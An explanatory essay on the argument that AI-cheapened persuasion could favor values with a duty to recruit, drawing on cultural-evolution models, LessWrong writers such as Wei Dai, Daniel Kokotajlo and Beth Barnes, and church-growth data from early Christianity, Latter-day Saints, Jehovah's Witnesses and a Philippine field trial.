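# Selection for proselytizing values when AI makes persuasion cheap

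## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Some religions, political movements and moral outlooks include a duty to win other people over, but most do not. Several writers on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence, have argued that this difference will matter far more once AI makes persuasion easy. Outlooks with a duty to recruit would then gain followers at the expense of the rest, whether or not they are truer or better, and might become permanent before people have finished working out what they value.

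Suppose two communities of ten thousand people each live in the same country and pay for the same AI assistant. One has a creed that obliges every member to bring outsiders into the faith. Members of the other love their way of life and will gladly explain it, but nothing in it requires them to convert anyone. Members of the missionary community ask the assistant to find neighbors who are lonely or in doubt, draft a letter that will move each of them, and keep up the correspondence for a year. Members of the other community ask for help with their accounts and the choir schedule. The assistant does all of this equally well. Ten years later, the missionary community has probably grown, with some of the other community's children among its new members. Both communities had the same technology, nobody needed to lie, and nobody compared the two ways of life on their merits.

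### How ideas spread

The argument draws on the study of cultural evolution, which is change over time in what a population believes and does. Culture here means information that people learn from one another, through teaching or imitation, and that affects how they behave. It evolves under three ordinary conditions: people differ in what they believe (variation), they pass on their beliefs roughly intact (transmission), and they pass on some beliefs more often than others, or drop them less often (differential spread). The mix of beliefs then shifts over time, even if no one plans or notices the shift.

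Suppose half the bakers in a town let their dough rise overnight, and their apprentices are slightly more likely than others to stay in the trade and keep the habit. After enough generations of apprentices, most of the town's bakers will work that way. The habit spreads the same way whether it makes better bread or just lets apprentices sleep later. This is why students of culture treat an idea's memetic fitness (how fast it gains holders compared with its rivals) as separate from its truth or worth.

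If engineers believe something false about steel, sooner or later a bridge will sag and they will drop the belief. Values get much less correction of this kind, because a community that adopts the wrong ones sees no comparable failure. Philosophers who make evolutionary debunking arguments contend that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that shows them to be epistemically defective: roughly, people would hold those values whether or not they were right. Dale and Saad apply these arguments to AI in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. A similar doubt applies when a value spreads through culture and owes its popularity to recruiting. Such a value may still be right, but the number of people who hold it is weak evidence that it is.

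How fast a view can spread depends a good deal on its route. A view passed only from parents to children spreads no faster than the families that hold it grow. Friends and colleagues pass views to each other within a single generation, so a new idea can spread through a university or an army in months. Teachers, preachers and broadcasters reach many people at once, though usually with one message for all of them. An AI system can have a broadcaster's reach and something like a friend's knowledge of each person it talks to. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) contrasts a celebrity endorsement, which a company cannot film afresh for each customer, with a chatbot companion that adapts the same message to its single listener.

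### Proselytizing and modest values

Proselytizing values include a duty to convert other people to them. Modest values include little or no such duty, but people can still hold them with conviction. A woman may be certain that eating animals is wrong and also think that everyone has to reach that conclusion alone. The difference is one of degree, and the natural measure is recruiting effort, the time or money that an average holder of a view spends each year on converting others.

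Some outlooks are hard to classify because they never mention converts but still give their holders a reason to seek them. For example, someone who wants to minimize suffering would get more done if others shared that goal. For this argument, such an outlook counts as proselytizing to the extent that its holders act on that reason.

The duty to recruit is distinct from other traits that help a view grow, such as persuasiveness, intolerance and high birth rates. Persuasiveness is the chance that a person who meets the view will adopt it. A good recipe is persuasive even if nobody feels obliged to preach it, and a street preacher can work for decades without converting anyone. Intolerance of rival views may keep members from leaving, but an intolerant sect can also refuse to admit outsiders. High birth rates add members through the family, without recruiting outsiders. Real movements mix these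 traits, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them caused the growth. The distinction matters here because making persuasion easier would affect the traits differently. It would multiply whatever effort people put into recruiting, but would have no obvious effect on how many children they have.

### Why intent alignment leaves the problem in place

Much AI safety research aims at intent-aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what its user wants, whatever the user's values are. This research is meant to prevent AI systems from pursuing goals of their own against the wishes of the people who run them. Its success would not change the outcome for the two communities, because the assistant in their story is already intent-aligned. It helped both the missionary and the choirmaster, and the outcomes differed because they asked for different things.

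This kind of alignment also doesn't protect the neighbor who receives the letters, because he is not the user. He could ask his own assistant, if he has one, to screen his mail, though how well that would work is part of the dispute. A developer could also build an assistant that declines to help with conversion, but that takes a separate decision about which uses of persuasion to allow. An AI can be perfectly faithful to its user even if no one has made that decision.

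### Where the argument came from

The argument took shape largely on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers discuss unfinished ideas. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described an early version of the worry. He imagined software that would take any conclusion, including a moral one, and a description of the audience, and produce the most convincing case for it. After that, he thought, nobody could take part in a discussion without the risk that someone would hijack their values. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) opens with this prediction and a question from another writer, Benquo, who asked whether most people already live in that world. If they do, people without a trusted filter would do well to ignore clever arguments and consider whether the speaker seems to be a friend. If Benquo is right, ordinary stubbornness is a defense that has had a long time to develop, and better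 arguments alone may not overcome it.

Dai still expected attack to be easier than defense. A manipulator can readily check whether an attempt has worked, because the target either professes the new values or does not, and developers can train an AI on this clear signal. Nobody has a comparable test for distinguishing manipulation from a helpful conversation. Dai saw a second imbalance, between people who think their values are simple and settled and people who are still unsure. The first group can tell their AI to block every message that might change their minds, but the second group cannot do that without giving up on learning anything. He discussed AI superpersuasion again in a Forethought podcast interview, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, along with whether people must solve "metaphilosophy" (the problem of what makes philosophical reasoning correct) before they can trust AIs on crucial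 questions about the long-run future.

Dai mostly describes attacks on individual minds. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, shifted the focus to whole populations. He compared ideologies to species in an ecosystem and persuasion tools to a change in the climate. These tools ranged from news feeds and chatbots to a "coach" that follows a conversation and advises the persuader on what to say next. Adherents would use them to convert outsiders and to keep one another committed. Since bigger movements have more money and data for building such tools, he expected a rapid transition to fewer and more powerful ideologies. A reader answered that the number might stay about the same while each ideology became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo conceded that he had perhaps emphasized the wrong thing.

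He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, defenses to improve too, and public reasoning to get somewhat worse. He gave a 5 percent chance that the problem would turn out to matter more than AI alignment. But he insisted that small gains count, and that a tool that raised a set of ideas' replication rate by 10 percent would be a big deal.

Kokotajlo attributes the imbalance to unequal access to the tools. He acknowledged that if every ideology had equally powerful tools, the balance among them might not change. The case of the two communities suggests that it could change even then, because the tools would have equal effects only if every group used them equally.

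Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, supplied the missing part of the argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). The essay draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run consequences of AI, though Barnes did not claim to speak for him. She wrote that ideologies already compete, and that the most successful are in part those that push their adherents to indoctrinate others and that retain the adherents they have. Several things currently keep this effect weak. An idea's success still depends partly on its accuracy and on luck, and converts and children adopt only a rough version of what others teach them.

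A duty to recruit keeps a creed spreading only if converts take on the duty too, so poor copying can stop its growth. If a missionary wins ten converts who enjoy the singing but never recruit anyone, the growth stops with them. An AI tutor or companion could prevent this by teaching each convert for years. It could also improve retention, which is how long a person keeps a view after taking it up. Barnes expected highly effective persuasion to improve both copying and retention, reduce the influence of truth on what people believe, and so create "more robust selection pressure for ideologies that aggressively spread themselves". She thought people would respond by shielding themselves and their children from rival AIs, in the extreme to the point of complete isolation.

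In tension with this conclusion, Barnes also warned in *Risks from AI persuasion* that developers who train AI systems on naive customer feedback will get systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe. Such an assistant would also help modest views keep their adherents. If everyone has one, proselytizers may find people harder to convert than before.

Barnes put the threat from AI persuasion at "maybe 10x smaller" than that from more standard alignment failure, in which AI systems seek power against human wishes. That estimate covers persuasion only as a problem distinct from alignment. Since the two overlap, she thought it might be equally reasonable to say that a quarter of the existential scenarios resembling alignment failure would have a significant component of society-wide persuasion. Both estimates also include state propaganda and commercial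 manipulation, so neither is specific to selection for proselytizing values.

There is another reason not to rely on the tenfold figure. Most of Barnes's essay is about whether persuasive AI will arrive well before AI that can plan strategically over long periods, since persuasion would then be just one of many tools for a power-seeking system. She gave 15 percent to highly competent persuasion arriving at least a year earlier, and 30 percent each to a persuasive companion and a persuasive assistant, and called these "very made-up numbers". But she suspected that she had focused too much on this question of timing. She wrote that the bigger risks may lie in a world that has solved alignment in a narrow sense but still lacks the philosophical competence to keep persuasion from damaging reflection, the process by which people, alone and together, work out what they would value after careful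 thought. The two communities live in that world, and she did not make her estimate mainly with it in mind.

Very little of this mechanism is unique to AI. Printing and radio also changed which ideas could spread, and values that spread well have always had an advantage. A skeptic could add that AI will also make people better at research and criticism, so what matters is how much more it improves persuasion than those skills. The case for treating AI as special is that it might make persuasion much easier and leave little time to adjust.

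### The argument in five premises

1. Recruiting effort differs between views. People with proselytizing values spend more time or money each year on converting others than people with modest values do, and they go on doing so when an AI can take over the work. If holders of modest values began to recruit just as hard in self-defense, the gap would close, though their values would then be less modest.

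2. AI turns effort into converts cheaply. An hour or a dollar spent on persuasion buys more lasting changes of mind than it used to. "Lasting" is the hard part. Burtell and Woodside point out that a person can appear to have been won over and then go on behaving as before, and Barnes notes that beliefs people profess as a badge of membership are probably easier to shift and matter less.

3. Converts recruit in turn. Each new member takes on the duty and sets an AI to work on others, so that growth compounds. Burtell and Woodside describe a different possibility, in which one sender persuades millions of people directly instead of waiting for them to persuade each other. That could move opinion very quickly, but it would favor whoever has the largest budget, and a creed with a duty to recruit would have no special advantage.

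4. Truth does not offset this. If better-supported views won people back as fast as recruiters won them over, cheap persuasion would amount to a great deal of wasted postage. The premise does not require truth to count for nothing. It requires the advantage of being right to be smaller than the advantage of recruiting harder, and this is easier to believe of values than of beliefs that people can test.

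5. The result becomes fixed before reflection ends. Writers on the long-term future use the term lock-in for an event after which far fewer outcomes for some feature of the world, such as its ruling values, remain likely. Without lock-in, a surge of missionary creeds would be one more swing in the history of opinion, and later generations could reverse it.

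## How a duty to recruit compounds

The example below uses simple arithmetic to show how the first three premises work together and where they can fail. The round numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real movement.

### A model with two views

Suppose everyone in a country holds either view A, which tells people to recruit, or view B, which mostly leaves others alone. A share x of people hold A, and the remaining 1 − x hold B. Each holder of A spends e_A dollars a year on recruiting, and each holder of B spends e_B. A recruiting conversation costs k dollars, counting time as money, so a holder of A has e_A/k conversations a year.

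Recruiters meet people at random, so a fraction x of A's conversations are with people who already agree and the remaining 1 − x are with outsiders. An outsider converts with probability p_A after hearing the case for A, or p_B after hearing the case for B. Converts immediately spend as much on recruiting as everyone else on their new side.

Each year A gains x(1 − x)e_A p_A/k of the population from B and loses x(1 − x)e_B p_B/k to it. Subtracting the losses from the gains gives

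dx/dt = s x(1 − x), where s = (e_A p_A − e_B p_B)/k.

This is logistic growth, which follows an S-shaped curve. While A is rare, nearly everyone its recruiters meet is an outsider, and A grows exponentially. Later, more and more of their conversations are with each other, and growth slows.

Suppose holders of A spend $100 a year on persuasion and holders of B spend $10, and one outsider in a thousand converts after a conversation with either side (p = 0.001). At $10 a conversation, each holder of A talks to ten people a year and wins a convert about once a century. A then takes about 510 years to grow from 1 percent of the population to 50 percent. Its membership initially grows by about 0.9 percent a year, roughly a quarter of the 3.42 percent that Psephizo's *What will revival look like?* cites from the sociologist Rodney Stark's work on early Christianity. If the price falls to $0.10,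 the same budget buys a thousand conversations and wins about one convert a year, so A reaches 50 percent in about 5 years. The early growth is still easy to miss, because A has only about 9 percent of the population halfway through that period.

### What a lower price changes

In this model the price of a conversation affects how fast A wins, but not whether it wins. Both sides pay the same k, so A gains at any price as long as e_A p_A is larger than e_B p_B, and it was already winning at $10. Speed matters because wars, migrations or new ideas will probably overtake a five-century trend long before it is complete, but may not overtake a five-year one. If only A's side had cheap persuasion, A would gain a further advantage, which is the unequal access that worried Kokotajlo.

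B keeps up with A only if it is e_A/e_B times as convincing, which here is ten times. If A wins over one outsider in a thousand, B has to win over one in a hundred. A smaller advantage only delays the result. When B is twice as convincing as A and conversations cost ten cents, A reaches 50 percent in 5.7 years instead of 5.1.

These results assume that people change their views only through recruiting. But families also pass on values, no matter how much effort a conversation takes. According to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published the first mathematical models of cultural transmission in 1973. Their later *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* treats parents, peers and other adults as separate routes of transmission.

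The economists Bisin, Carvalho and Verdier (2020), in *Cultural Transmission and Religion*, set out a simple model of upbringing. Each parent has one child and passes on a view directly with some fixed probability. If that fails, the child copies an adult picked at random. The share of people with the view then follows the same logistic equation as before, except that s is now the difference between the two groups' success rates as parents. Recruiting and upbringing can therefore go into one equation:

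dx/dt = (s + f) x(1 − x),

where f is the yearly advantage that A gets from births and upbringing. It is negative if B has that advantage.

Suppose parents who hold B pass it on directly 80 percent of the time, and parents who hold A do so 50 percent of the time. Over a thirty-year generation, that difference makes f about −0.01 a year. In this case, lowering the price of a conversation changes which value gains. At $10, s is 0.009, so B slowly gains. Below $9, A gains, and at ten cents A reaches half the population in 5.2 years, almost as fast as if upbringing made no difference.

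Upbringing still matters a lot, at least in religion. In *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026) surveyed students in Perth, Australia, along with their relatives and friends. In 582 groups with at least one parent and one friend, they estimated how strongly parents and friends each predicted the student's answers, holding the other constant. The weights for religiosity were 0.52 for parents and 0.27 for friends, and those for politics were 0.31 and 0.30. These weights may overstate influence, since children also inherit their parents' genes and students choose friends who resemble them. Still, a modest religion that survives mainly because members raise their children in it depends on the kind of transmission that AI persuasion speeds up least.

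### Outsiders have limited attention

A conversation also takes the listener's time, and the model so far sets no limit on that time. At ten cents a conversation, each person in the country would at first receive about 110 approaches a year, mostly from holders of B, who are far more numerous at that point. By the time half the population held A, each person would receive 550 a year.

Suppose instead that people will listen to only fifty a year, picked at random from all the approaches they receive. Once there are more approaches than that, a side can win more attention only by taking it from the other approaches, and the equation becomes

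dx/dt = 50(e_A p_A − e_B p_B) x(1 − x)/(e_A x + e_B(1 − x)).

A now takes about 24 years to reach 50 percent instead of 5. With these numbers, the price k has no effect once it falls below about 22 cents, so a further cut from ten cents to one cent makes no difference. A still wins because its side makes more than its share of the approaches, but as it grows, its recruiters increasingly compete with each other for the same listeners.

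If people will listen to only five approaches a year and B keeps its advantage in upbringing, A climbs to about 39 percent and stops. By then, crowding has slowed A's recruiting to the rate at which B gains people through its families. Limited attention protects the modest view permanently here, but only because B also has the advantage in upbringing.

Before AI, the recruiter's time was usually scarcer than the listener's. The mathematician John Hayward (2018), in *Mathematical Modeling of Church Growth*, points out that a missionary can visit only so many homes in a day and keep up only so many friendships. His model therefore gives each recruiter a fixed number of contacts, however large the population. AI could remove much of that limit, but listeners would have no more time than before.

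### Converts who leave or stop recruiting

Another assumption so far is that people leave A only when someone from B persuades them. If another 5 percent of A's members drift back to B each year without prompting, a small group can grow only if s is above 0.05, which in the illustration means a price below $1.80. The price can then determine whether a movement spreads at all. At $10, A slowly dies out, and at ten cents it levels off at about 94 percent.

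Epidemics have thresholds of the same kind. A disease spreads only if each patient infects more than one other person before recovering. Henrich and Boyd (2002) note that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman derived some of their models explicitly from the study of disease. An early example, Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza's *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission* (1976), considers people who are all born in one state but may move to another before adulthood, through learning or something like infection.

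Hayward applies the epidemic model to churches. He divides the population into unbelievers, enthusiasts who recruit, and inactive believers who recruit almost nobody. Some converts become enthusiasts, and the rest are inactive from the start. Enthusiasts eventually become inactive too. They may run out of friends outside the church or come to prefer work inside it.

Let C be the number of converts that one enthusiast would make before becoming inactive if everyone else were an unbeliever, and let g be the fraction of converts who become enthusiasts. The number of enthusiasts grows only if

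gC > 1/(share of unbelievers in the population).

If nine people in ten are unbelievers, each enthusiast has to be capable of producing at least 1.11 new enthusiasts for the group to replace itself. If only half are unbelievers, the figure is 2. The church's growth therefore raises the threshold until enthusiasts no longer replace themselves, and the revival ends with many people still unconverted.

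Hayward gives the example of a town of 50,000 with a tiny church, in which every ten enthusiasts make 22 converts and 11 of those become enthusiasts. The church gains about 9,000 members, less than a fifth of the town, before growth stops. In the same equations, if each enthusiast produced two more instead of 1.1, about 80 percent of the town would convert. Hayward also found that making each recruiter more effective increases growth more than adding recruiters does, because gains in effectiveness compound and a larger starting group does not. AI that makes persuasion easier increases each recruiter's effectiveness, so its effect on growth compounds.

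The two-view illustration changes considerably if holders of A recruit for two years and then stop, half of their converts become recruiters, and B doesn't try to win anyone back. At ten cents a conversation, each recruiter could produce exactly one other recruiter, just short of the threshold, and A's share rises from 1 percent to about 19 percent and stops. At five cents, it reaches about 81 percent.

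| Price of a conversation | Time for A to go from 1% to 50%, simple model | The same, if people listen to 50 approaches a year | Final share of A, if recruiters stop after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 510 years | 510 years | 1.02% |
| $1 | 51 years | 51 years | 1.2% |
| $0.10 | 5 years | 24 years | 19% |
| $0.01 | 6 months | 24 years | nearly 100% |

Hayward compared his model with data from one event, the Welsh revival of 1904–5. Church members rose from 48.94 percent of Welsh adults at the end of 1904 to 53.43 percent a year later. He assumed that about 800 people had become enthusiasts by the start of 1905, that half of all converts became enthusiasts, and that the revival lasted twelve months. The equations reproduce the rise if the average enthusiast was active for less than a week in total and won about two converts, one of whom became an enthusiast.

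This is a weak test because Hayward had only one year's rise to match and could adjust both the length and the strength of the enthusiasm, so the model was almost certain to fit. He also had to assume that the Anglican church grew at the same rate as the others, and he says there is no easy way to estimate from these data how many converts became enthusiasts. The exercise shows only that short bursts of recruiting could have produced the rise.

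Later versions extend the basic model. *Results of the Limited Enthusiasm Model with Demographics* adds births, deaths and members who leave. A church then declines if it loses people faster than it makes converts, and a falling birth rate can reveal that its recruiting was already too weak. Churches that recruit little are also especially sensitive to losing their members' children. *A deterministic model for church growth with internal revival* lets inactive members regain their enthusiasm, so a church can sometimes survive even when its recruiters fall short of the usual threshold.

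### How well the logistic curve fits real data

The physicist Richard Wiener and the applied mathematicians Daniel Abrams and Haley Yaple tested an equation very close to the two-view model on many more cases. Abrams, Yaple and Wiener (2011), in *Dynamics of Social Group Competition*, divided each society into people with a religion and people without one. They assumed that people switch more readily to a group that is larger, and to one with more "perceived utility", which covers everything else that makes membership attractive, from economic benefits to spiritual fit. If x is the unaffiliated share and u is the utility of being unaffiliated on a scale from 0 to 1, people move to that group at the rate c xᵃ u. The constant c sets the speed, and the exponent a sets how much group size matters. When a is 1, the result is logistic growth again:

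dx/dt = c(2u − 1) x(1 − x).

They fitted this equation to 85 sets of census data. In an earlier version of the paper, *A mathematical model of social group competition* (2010), they say that each set had at least five data points and that the sets came from nine countries, including Australia, Canada, Ireland and the Netherlands. They used the same c and a everywhere, but chose a separate u and starting share for each place. The best value of a was near 1, and the curves matched the data well. For the Netherlands, u was 0.56, which implies that nearly 70 percent of the country will be unaffiliated by the middle of the century.

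If c is about 0.2, as they estimate, the Dutch figure corresponds to an s of 0.024 a year. That is faster than view A at $10 a conversation and far slower than view A at ten cents. But in every society they examined, the growing group was the unaffiliated, most of whom have no duty to convert anyone. Something outweighed any recruiting the religions did, but the equation can measure an advantage without identifying its source.

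The effect of cheap persuasion on such an advantage depends on why secular views spread. If they spread because they are more convincing in conversation, a lower price would speed them up too. If they spread through schooling, wealth or security, the advantage belongs in f, and a lower price would not increase it. In that case, an advantage as large as the Dutch one would hold off view A at $10 a conversation but not below $3.75.

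A good fit is also easier to get than the number of data sets suggests, because many gradual changes look like part of an S-curve. Abrams and colleagues concede that logistic growth would be a reasonable default assumption even without their theory. *An improved mathematical model of social group competition* (2011) presents a model in which a group's usefulness depends on its size. It also fits the available data well but gives a qualitatively different forecast. Census curves of this length cannot show which mechanism is at work or whether the smaller group will disappear.

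### Conformity and closed circles

The exponent a matters because people often follow the majority. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson brought this tendency, called conformist bias, into the study of cultural evolution. It makes a common view attract more people than its share of the population would suggest. In the model of Abrams and colleagues, this corresponds to an a above 1. Each view is then secure once it is common enough, so the outcome depends on how common each view is at the start.

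Suppose the chance that a conversation succeeds is proportional to the share of people who already hold the view. With the same budgets as before, A grows only if it starts with more than about 9 percent of the population. From 1 percent it shrinks, and cheaper conversations make it shrink faster. Conformity therefore protects a modest majority well against a new missionary creed, but much less against one that is already large, because above 9 percent it starts to work in A's favor. The census data do not rule out a mild effect of this kind, since a range of values around 1 fitted almost equally well.

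Real people also talk mostly to others like themselves, but this may only delay a modest group's decline. Abrams and colleagues simulated 500 people in two tight clusters with few links between them. Even when links within the clusters were 100 times as common as links across, one side took over almost exactly as it would have without the clusters. The main difference was a delay, which grew slowly as links across became rarer. Making those links ten times rarer adds a fixed number of years instead of multiplying the wait by ten, because only the first few conversions in a cluster depend on outsiders. After that, the new converts influence their neighbors.

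Hayward is less sure that a few links are enough. He suspects that many churches fail to grow because they have contact with too little of the population. The Toronto Blessing, a revival movement that began in 1994, spread through churches but had no direct observable effect on unbelievers. The simulation and Hayward's account probably differ because of how long people stay active. In the simulation, members never stop influencing others, so even a rare link eventually carries the view across. Hayward's enthusiasts may become inactive before they meet anyone outside their circle. If an AI kept recruiting after its owner lost interest, the simulation would be the better guide.

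Some groups cut their links on purpose. Bisin and colleagues mention the Amish and the Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews, who live apart from the surrounding society partly to keep its influence away from their children. The simulation suggests that this works only if the separation is almost complete. Members who never change their minds can also protect a group. *Nonequilibrium phase transitions and absorbing states* (2024), which models committed believers, uncommitted believers and the unaffiliated, draws on earlier findings that a few inflexible people can greatly change the outcome. In the two-view model, A could win over at most the people who are open to it.

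### Groups that recruit in reply

The two-view model keeps each side's effort fixed even as one of them disappears, which is hard to believe of people who care about their way of life. Bisin and Verdier, in earlier work that Bisin and colleagues describe, let parents choose how much effort to put into passing on their views. Parents weigh the burden of that effort against how much they would mind if their child took up the other view. Members of a large group can make less effort, because a child who copies a random adult will probably end up with the family's view anyway. Members of a small group cannot count on this, so they try harder as their numbers fall.

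As a result, neither view dies out. Each group's final share of the population equals its share of the total concern, so two groups that mind equally end up with half each, and a group that minds ten times as much as the other ends up with ten elevenths.

Suppose each side in the two-view model spends in proportion to the other side's share of the population, up to $100 a year for a holder of A and $10 for a holder of B. A then settles at about 91 percent and B at 9 percent, whatever the price of conversation. To keep half the population, B's holders would have to mind losing people as much as A's holders do. They could do that and still think it wrong to seek converts, as long as they worked hard enough to keep their own members and children.

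There is some evidence that minorities do respond like this. Bisin, Topa and Verdier compared American states using survey data from 1972 to 1996 and found that religious minorities put more effort into passing on their faith than majorities did, and more often married within it. In their simulations, minority religions leveled off at higher shares than a straight-line forecast would give. In British data, however, Patacchini and Zenou found that parents tried harder when the people around them shared their views, which would speed up a minority's decline.

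Their later study of American teenagers found both patterns. Religious parents tried harder to pass on their outlook when more of their children's friends were religious, and non-religious parents tried harder when fewer of the friends shared theirs. If holders of other modest values are like those non-religious parents, they will resist more as they become outnumbered. But all of this evidence is about parents raising children, and people who try harder to pass on their values to their own children may still be unwilling to recruit strangers.

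## What history shows about beliefs that recruit

Missionary religions have been recruiting for two thousand years, and some of them count both their recruiters and their converts. Their records let us test two premises: that people with a duty to recruit work much harder at it than others, and that their converts recruit in turn, so that growth compounds.

### Early Christianity

Rodney Stark's *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) is the best-known argument that a religion can spread through compound growth. Stark assumed that there were about 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and that their number grew by 40 percent a decade. That gives about 7,500 in the year 100, 218,000 in 200, 6.3 million in 300 and 34 million in 350, a little over half of an empire of 60 million people. The average Christian could sustain this rate by winning one convert every twenty-five years, beyond replacing those who died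 or left. Earlier authorities, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, thought that such growth must have needed mass conversions, perhaps set off by miracles.

Stark thought converts came mostly through friends and relatives. In the 1960s he and the sociologist John Lofland studied a small American group devoted to the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, and found that people joined when their ties to members became stronger than their ties to outsiders. Stark also cited records from a Latter-day Saint (Mormon) mission, where about one in a thousand calls on strangers led to a conversion, compared with one in two first meetings in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of friendship, since a person who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house may already be curious. But recruitment through personal ties helps explain how growth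 could continue for centuries, because each convert brought a new circle of friends and relatives within reach.

Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, compares this process to a chemical reaction that speeds up as its product accumulates. He also reports that several years after making his estimates, Stark learned of work by Roger Bagnall, a classicist who had reconstructed the growth of Christianity in Egypt, largely from the names in surviving papyri. Bagnall's figures rise in roughly the same way as Stark's. Because the two men worked separately, the agreement gives Stark's curve some support, though Egypt was only one province and a name is indirect evidence of what someone believed.

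Ehrman, in *How Fast Did Early Christianity Grow*, reports that experts received Stark's book poorly and that Stark used ancient sources uncritically. Stark guessed a starting number of Christians, took a plausible later number from historians, and calculated that growth of 40 percent a decade would connect them. In *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, Ehrman starts instead with the 20 or so followers described in the New Testament, who would have had to grow by 56 percent a decade to reach 6 million by 312. He also finds it unsurprising that Stark, an expert on the Latter-day Saints, was drawn to a rate close to their average of about 43 percent.

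Keith Hopkins, a historian of Rome, used almost the same curve in a 1998 article, which the blogger Heller excerpts at length. But Hopkins called his figures "numerical metaphors" and warned readers not to take them as statements of fact. Heller notes that the historian Peter Heather later attacked this way of modeling the numbers in his book *Christendom* (2022).

The cause of growth can also change while the curve stays smooth. Hopkins places the greatest growth in two periods, the third century and the decades after the emperor Constantine converted and the church allied itself with the Roman state. On Stark's curve there were about 9.4 million Christians in 312, the usual date for Constantine's conversion, and about 34 million in 350. About 24 million were therefore added after imperial favor gave people new reasons to join. Recruiting explains the growth before 312 much better than the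 growth after it, because the earlier Christians had no government behind them and ancient populations grew far too slowly for births to account for the increase.

Hopkins's article is also relevant to Beth Barnes's suggestion that poor copying holds ideologies back. He estimated that only about 42 of the 7,000 Christians in the year 100 were men who could read and write fluently, though he meant 42 only as a symbol for a small number. Most congregations would have had no such man, and scattered groups could hardly keep their beliefs uniform. Christianity grew anyway, so the habit of converting others must have survived much bad copying.

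### Stark's forecast for the Latter-day Saints

In 1984 Stark also projected the growth of the Latter-day Saints, who had about 4.6 million members in 1980. He calculated that they would have more than 60 million by 2080 if they grew by 30 percent a decade, and about 265 million if they grew by 50 percent. Those rates imply about 15 million and 28 million members in 2025. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) reported 17,887,212 members at the end of that year.

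That is within Stark's range, but the growth rate has been falling for decades. Meridian Magazine's *The Church of Jesus Christ Statistical Report* gives rounded totals for earlier years.

| Year | Members | Increase over ten years | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | nearly 6 million | | |
| 1995 | 9.3 million | 3.3 million | 55% |
| 2005 | 12.5 million | 3.2 million | 34% |
| 2015 | 15.6 million | 3.1 million | 25% |
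| 2025 | 17.9 million | 2.3 million | 15% |

The church added about the same number of people in each of three decades and fewer in the fourth, whereas compound growth would have added more each decade. It won a record 385,490 converts in 2025, but the previous high was 330,877 in 1990 (Church News, 2026), when it had less than half as many members and so won about twice as many converts per member.

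The slowdown in the Latter-day Saint church's growth fits Hayward's account of church growth, in which enthusiasts run out of friends they can reach and many converts never recruit anyone. The church cannot have run short of outsiders, since its members make up only about 0.2 percent of the world's people.

Many also leave the church. Religion News Service's *How the LDS church is growing and shrinking* (2026) compares the record year with results from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, in which the share of US adults who call themselves Latter-day Saints was the lowest in the survey's nearly twenty years. The church's total includes people who have stopped attending but never resigned. LDS Church Growth's *2025 Statisical Report* (2026), an independent analysis, shows that membership rose by 2.16 percent in 2025, while the number of congregations rose by only 1.17 percent.

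### What a convert has cost in labor

The church had 78,596 full-time teaching missionaries at the end of 2025, or one for every 4.9 converts that year. Each convert therefore took an average of ten to eleven weeks of one missionary's work, or about 640 hours assuming a sixty-hour week. This estimate leaves out the time of ordinary members who introduced their friends, and it includes some converts who would have joined without missionaries.

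Jehovah's Witnesses, who expect every member to preach, published a more direct measure until recently. Members reported the hours they spent preaching. Their *2023 Grand Totals* lists 1.79 billion hours and 269,517 baptisms, or about 6,600 hours per baptism. The ratio in their *2022 Grand Totals* is about 10,300 hours. No later figure exists because the Witnesses' leaders announced in October 2023 that members would stop counting their time (Fortune, 2023).

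The average publisher, as Jehovah's Witnesses call an active preacher, preached for 208 hours in the 2023 reporting year, about four hours a week. Most people spend no time trying to convert strangers, so the first premise has good support here. But the preaching produced few converts for the effort. There was one baptism for every 32 publishers, and some of the people baptized must have been Witnesses' own children. Publishers conducted 27 Bible studies in an average month for every person baptized during the year. After deaths and departures, the number of publishers grew by 1.3 percent.

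Jehovah's Witnesses put ten times as much effort into each convert as Latter-day Saints do, partly because their converts usually study for months before baptism and know they will have to preach afterwards. Latter-day Saint missionaries can baptize someone within weeks. A convert who takes more effort to win but goes on to recruit may do more for a church's growth than several who take less and drift away.

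If labor is valued at $10 an hour, a Latter-day Saint convert cost about $6,400 and a Jehovah's Witness convert about $66,000. The two-view model started with a price of $10 a conversation and one convert per thousand conversations, or $10,000 a convert. That figure was invented, but it falls between the two church figures, so it is realistic for churches of this kind.

The number of converts does not rise in proportion to hours spent preaching. Jehovah's Witnesses spent 19 percent more hours preaching in 2023 than in 2022 but baptized 85 percent more people. They had gone back to knocking on doors in September 2022, after more than two years of relying on letters and phone calls during the pandemic. Meeting people in person may have worked better, but some of the increase could have come from people who had put off baptism until normal gatherings resumed.

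### A randomized trial of evangelism

None of these churches has a control group, so their figures cannot show how many converts would have joined anyway. J-PAL's *Belief Systems and Poverty Alleviation in the Philippines* summarizes an experiment that can, run by the economists Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan. They worked with International Care Ministries, an evangelical Protestant charity that offered poor families a fifteen-week course in religious values, health and earning a living.

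The researchers chose 320 communities that the charity had never visited and randomly assigned them to four groups of 80. The study included 7,999 of the communities' poorest households. One group received the whole course, and another received only the health and livelihood lessons. A third received only the values lessons, which a local pastor taught, and the fourth received nothing. About 69 percent of people in the communities were Catholic, 21 percent were Protestant, and only 2 percent said they were not religious at all.

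Six months after the course ended, people who had been offered the values lessons scored 0.08 to 0.13 standard deviations higher on measures of religiosity. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd or 55th. Their monthly income was also 9.2 percent higher, although they did not consume more or work longer hours. Thirty months after the course, neither gain remained.

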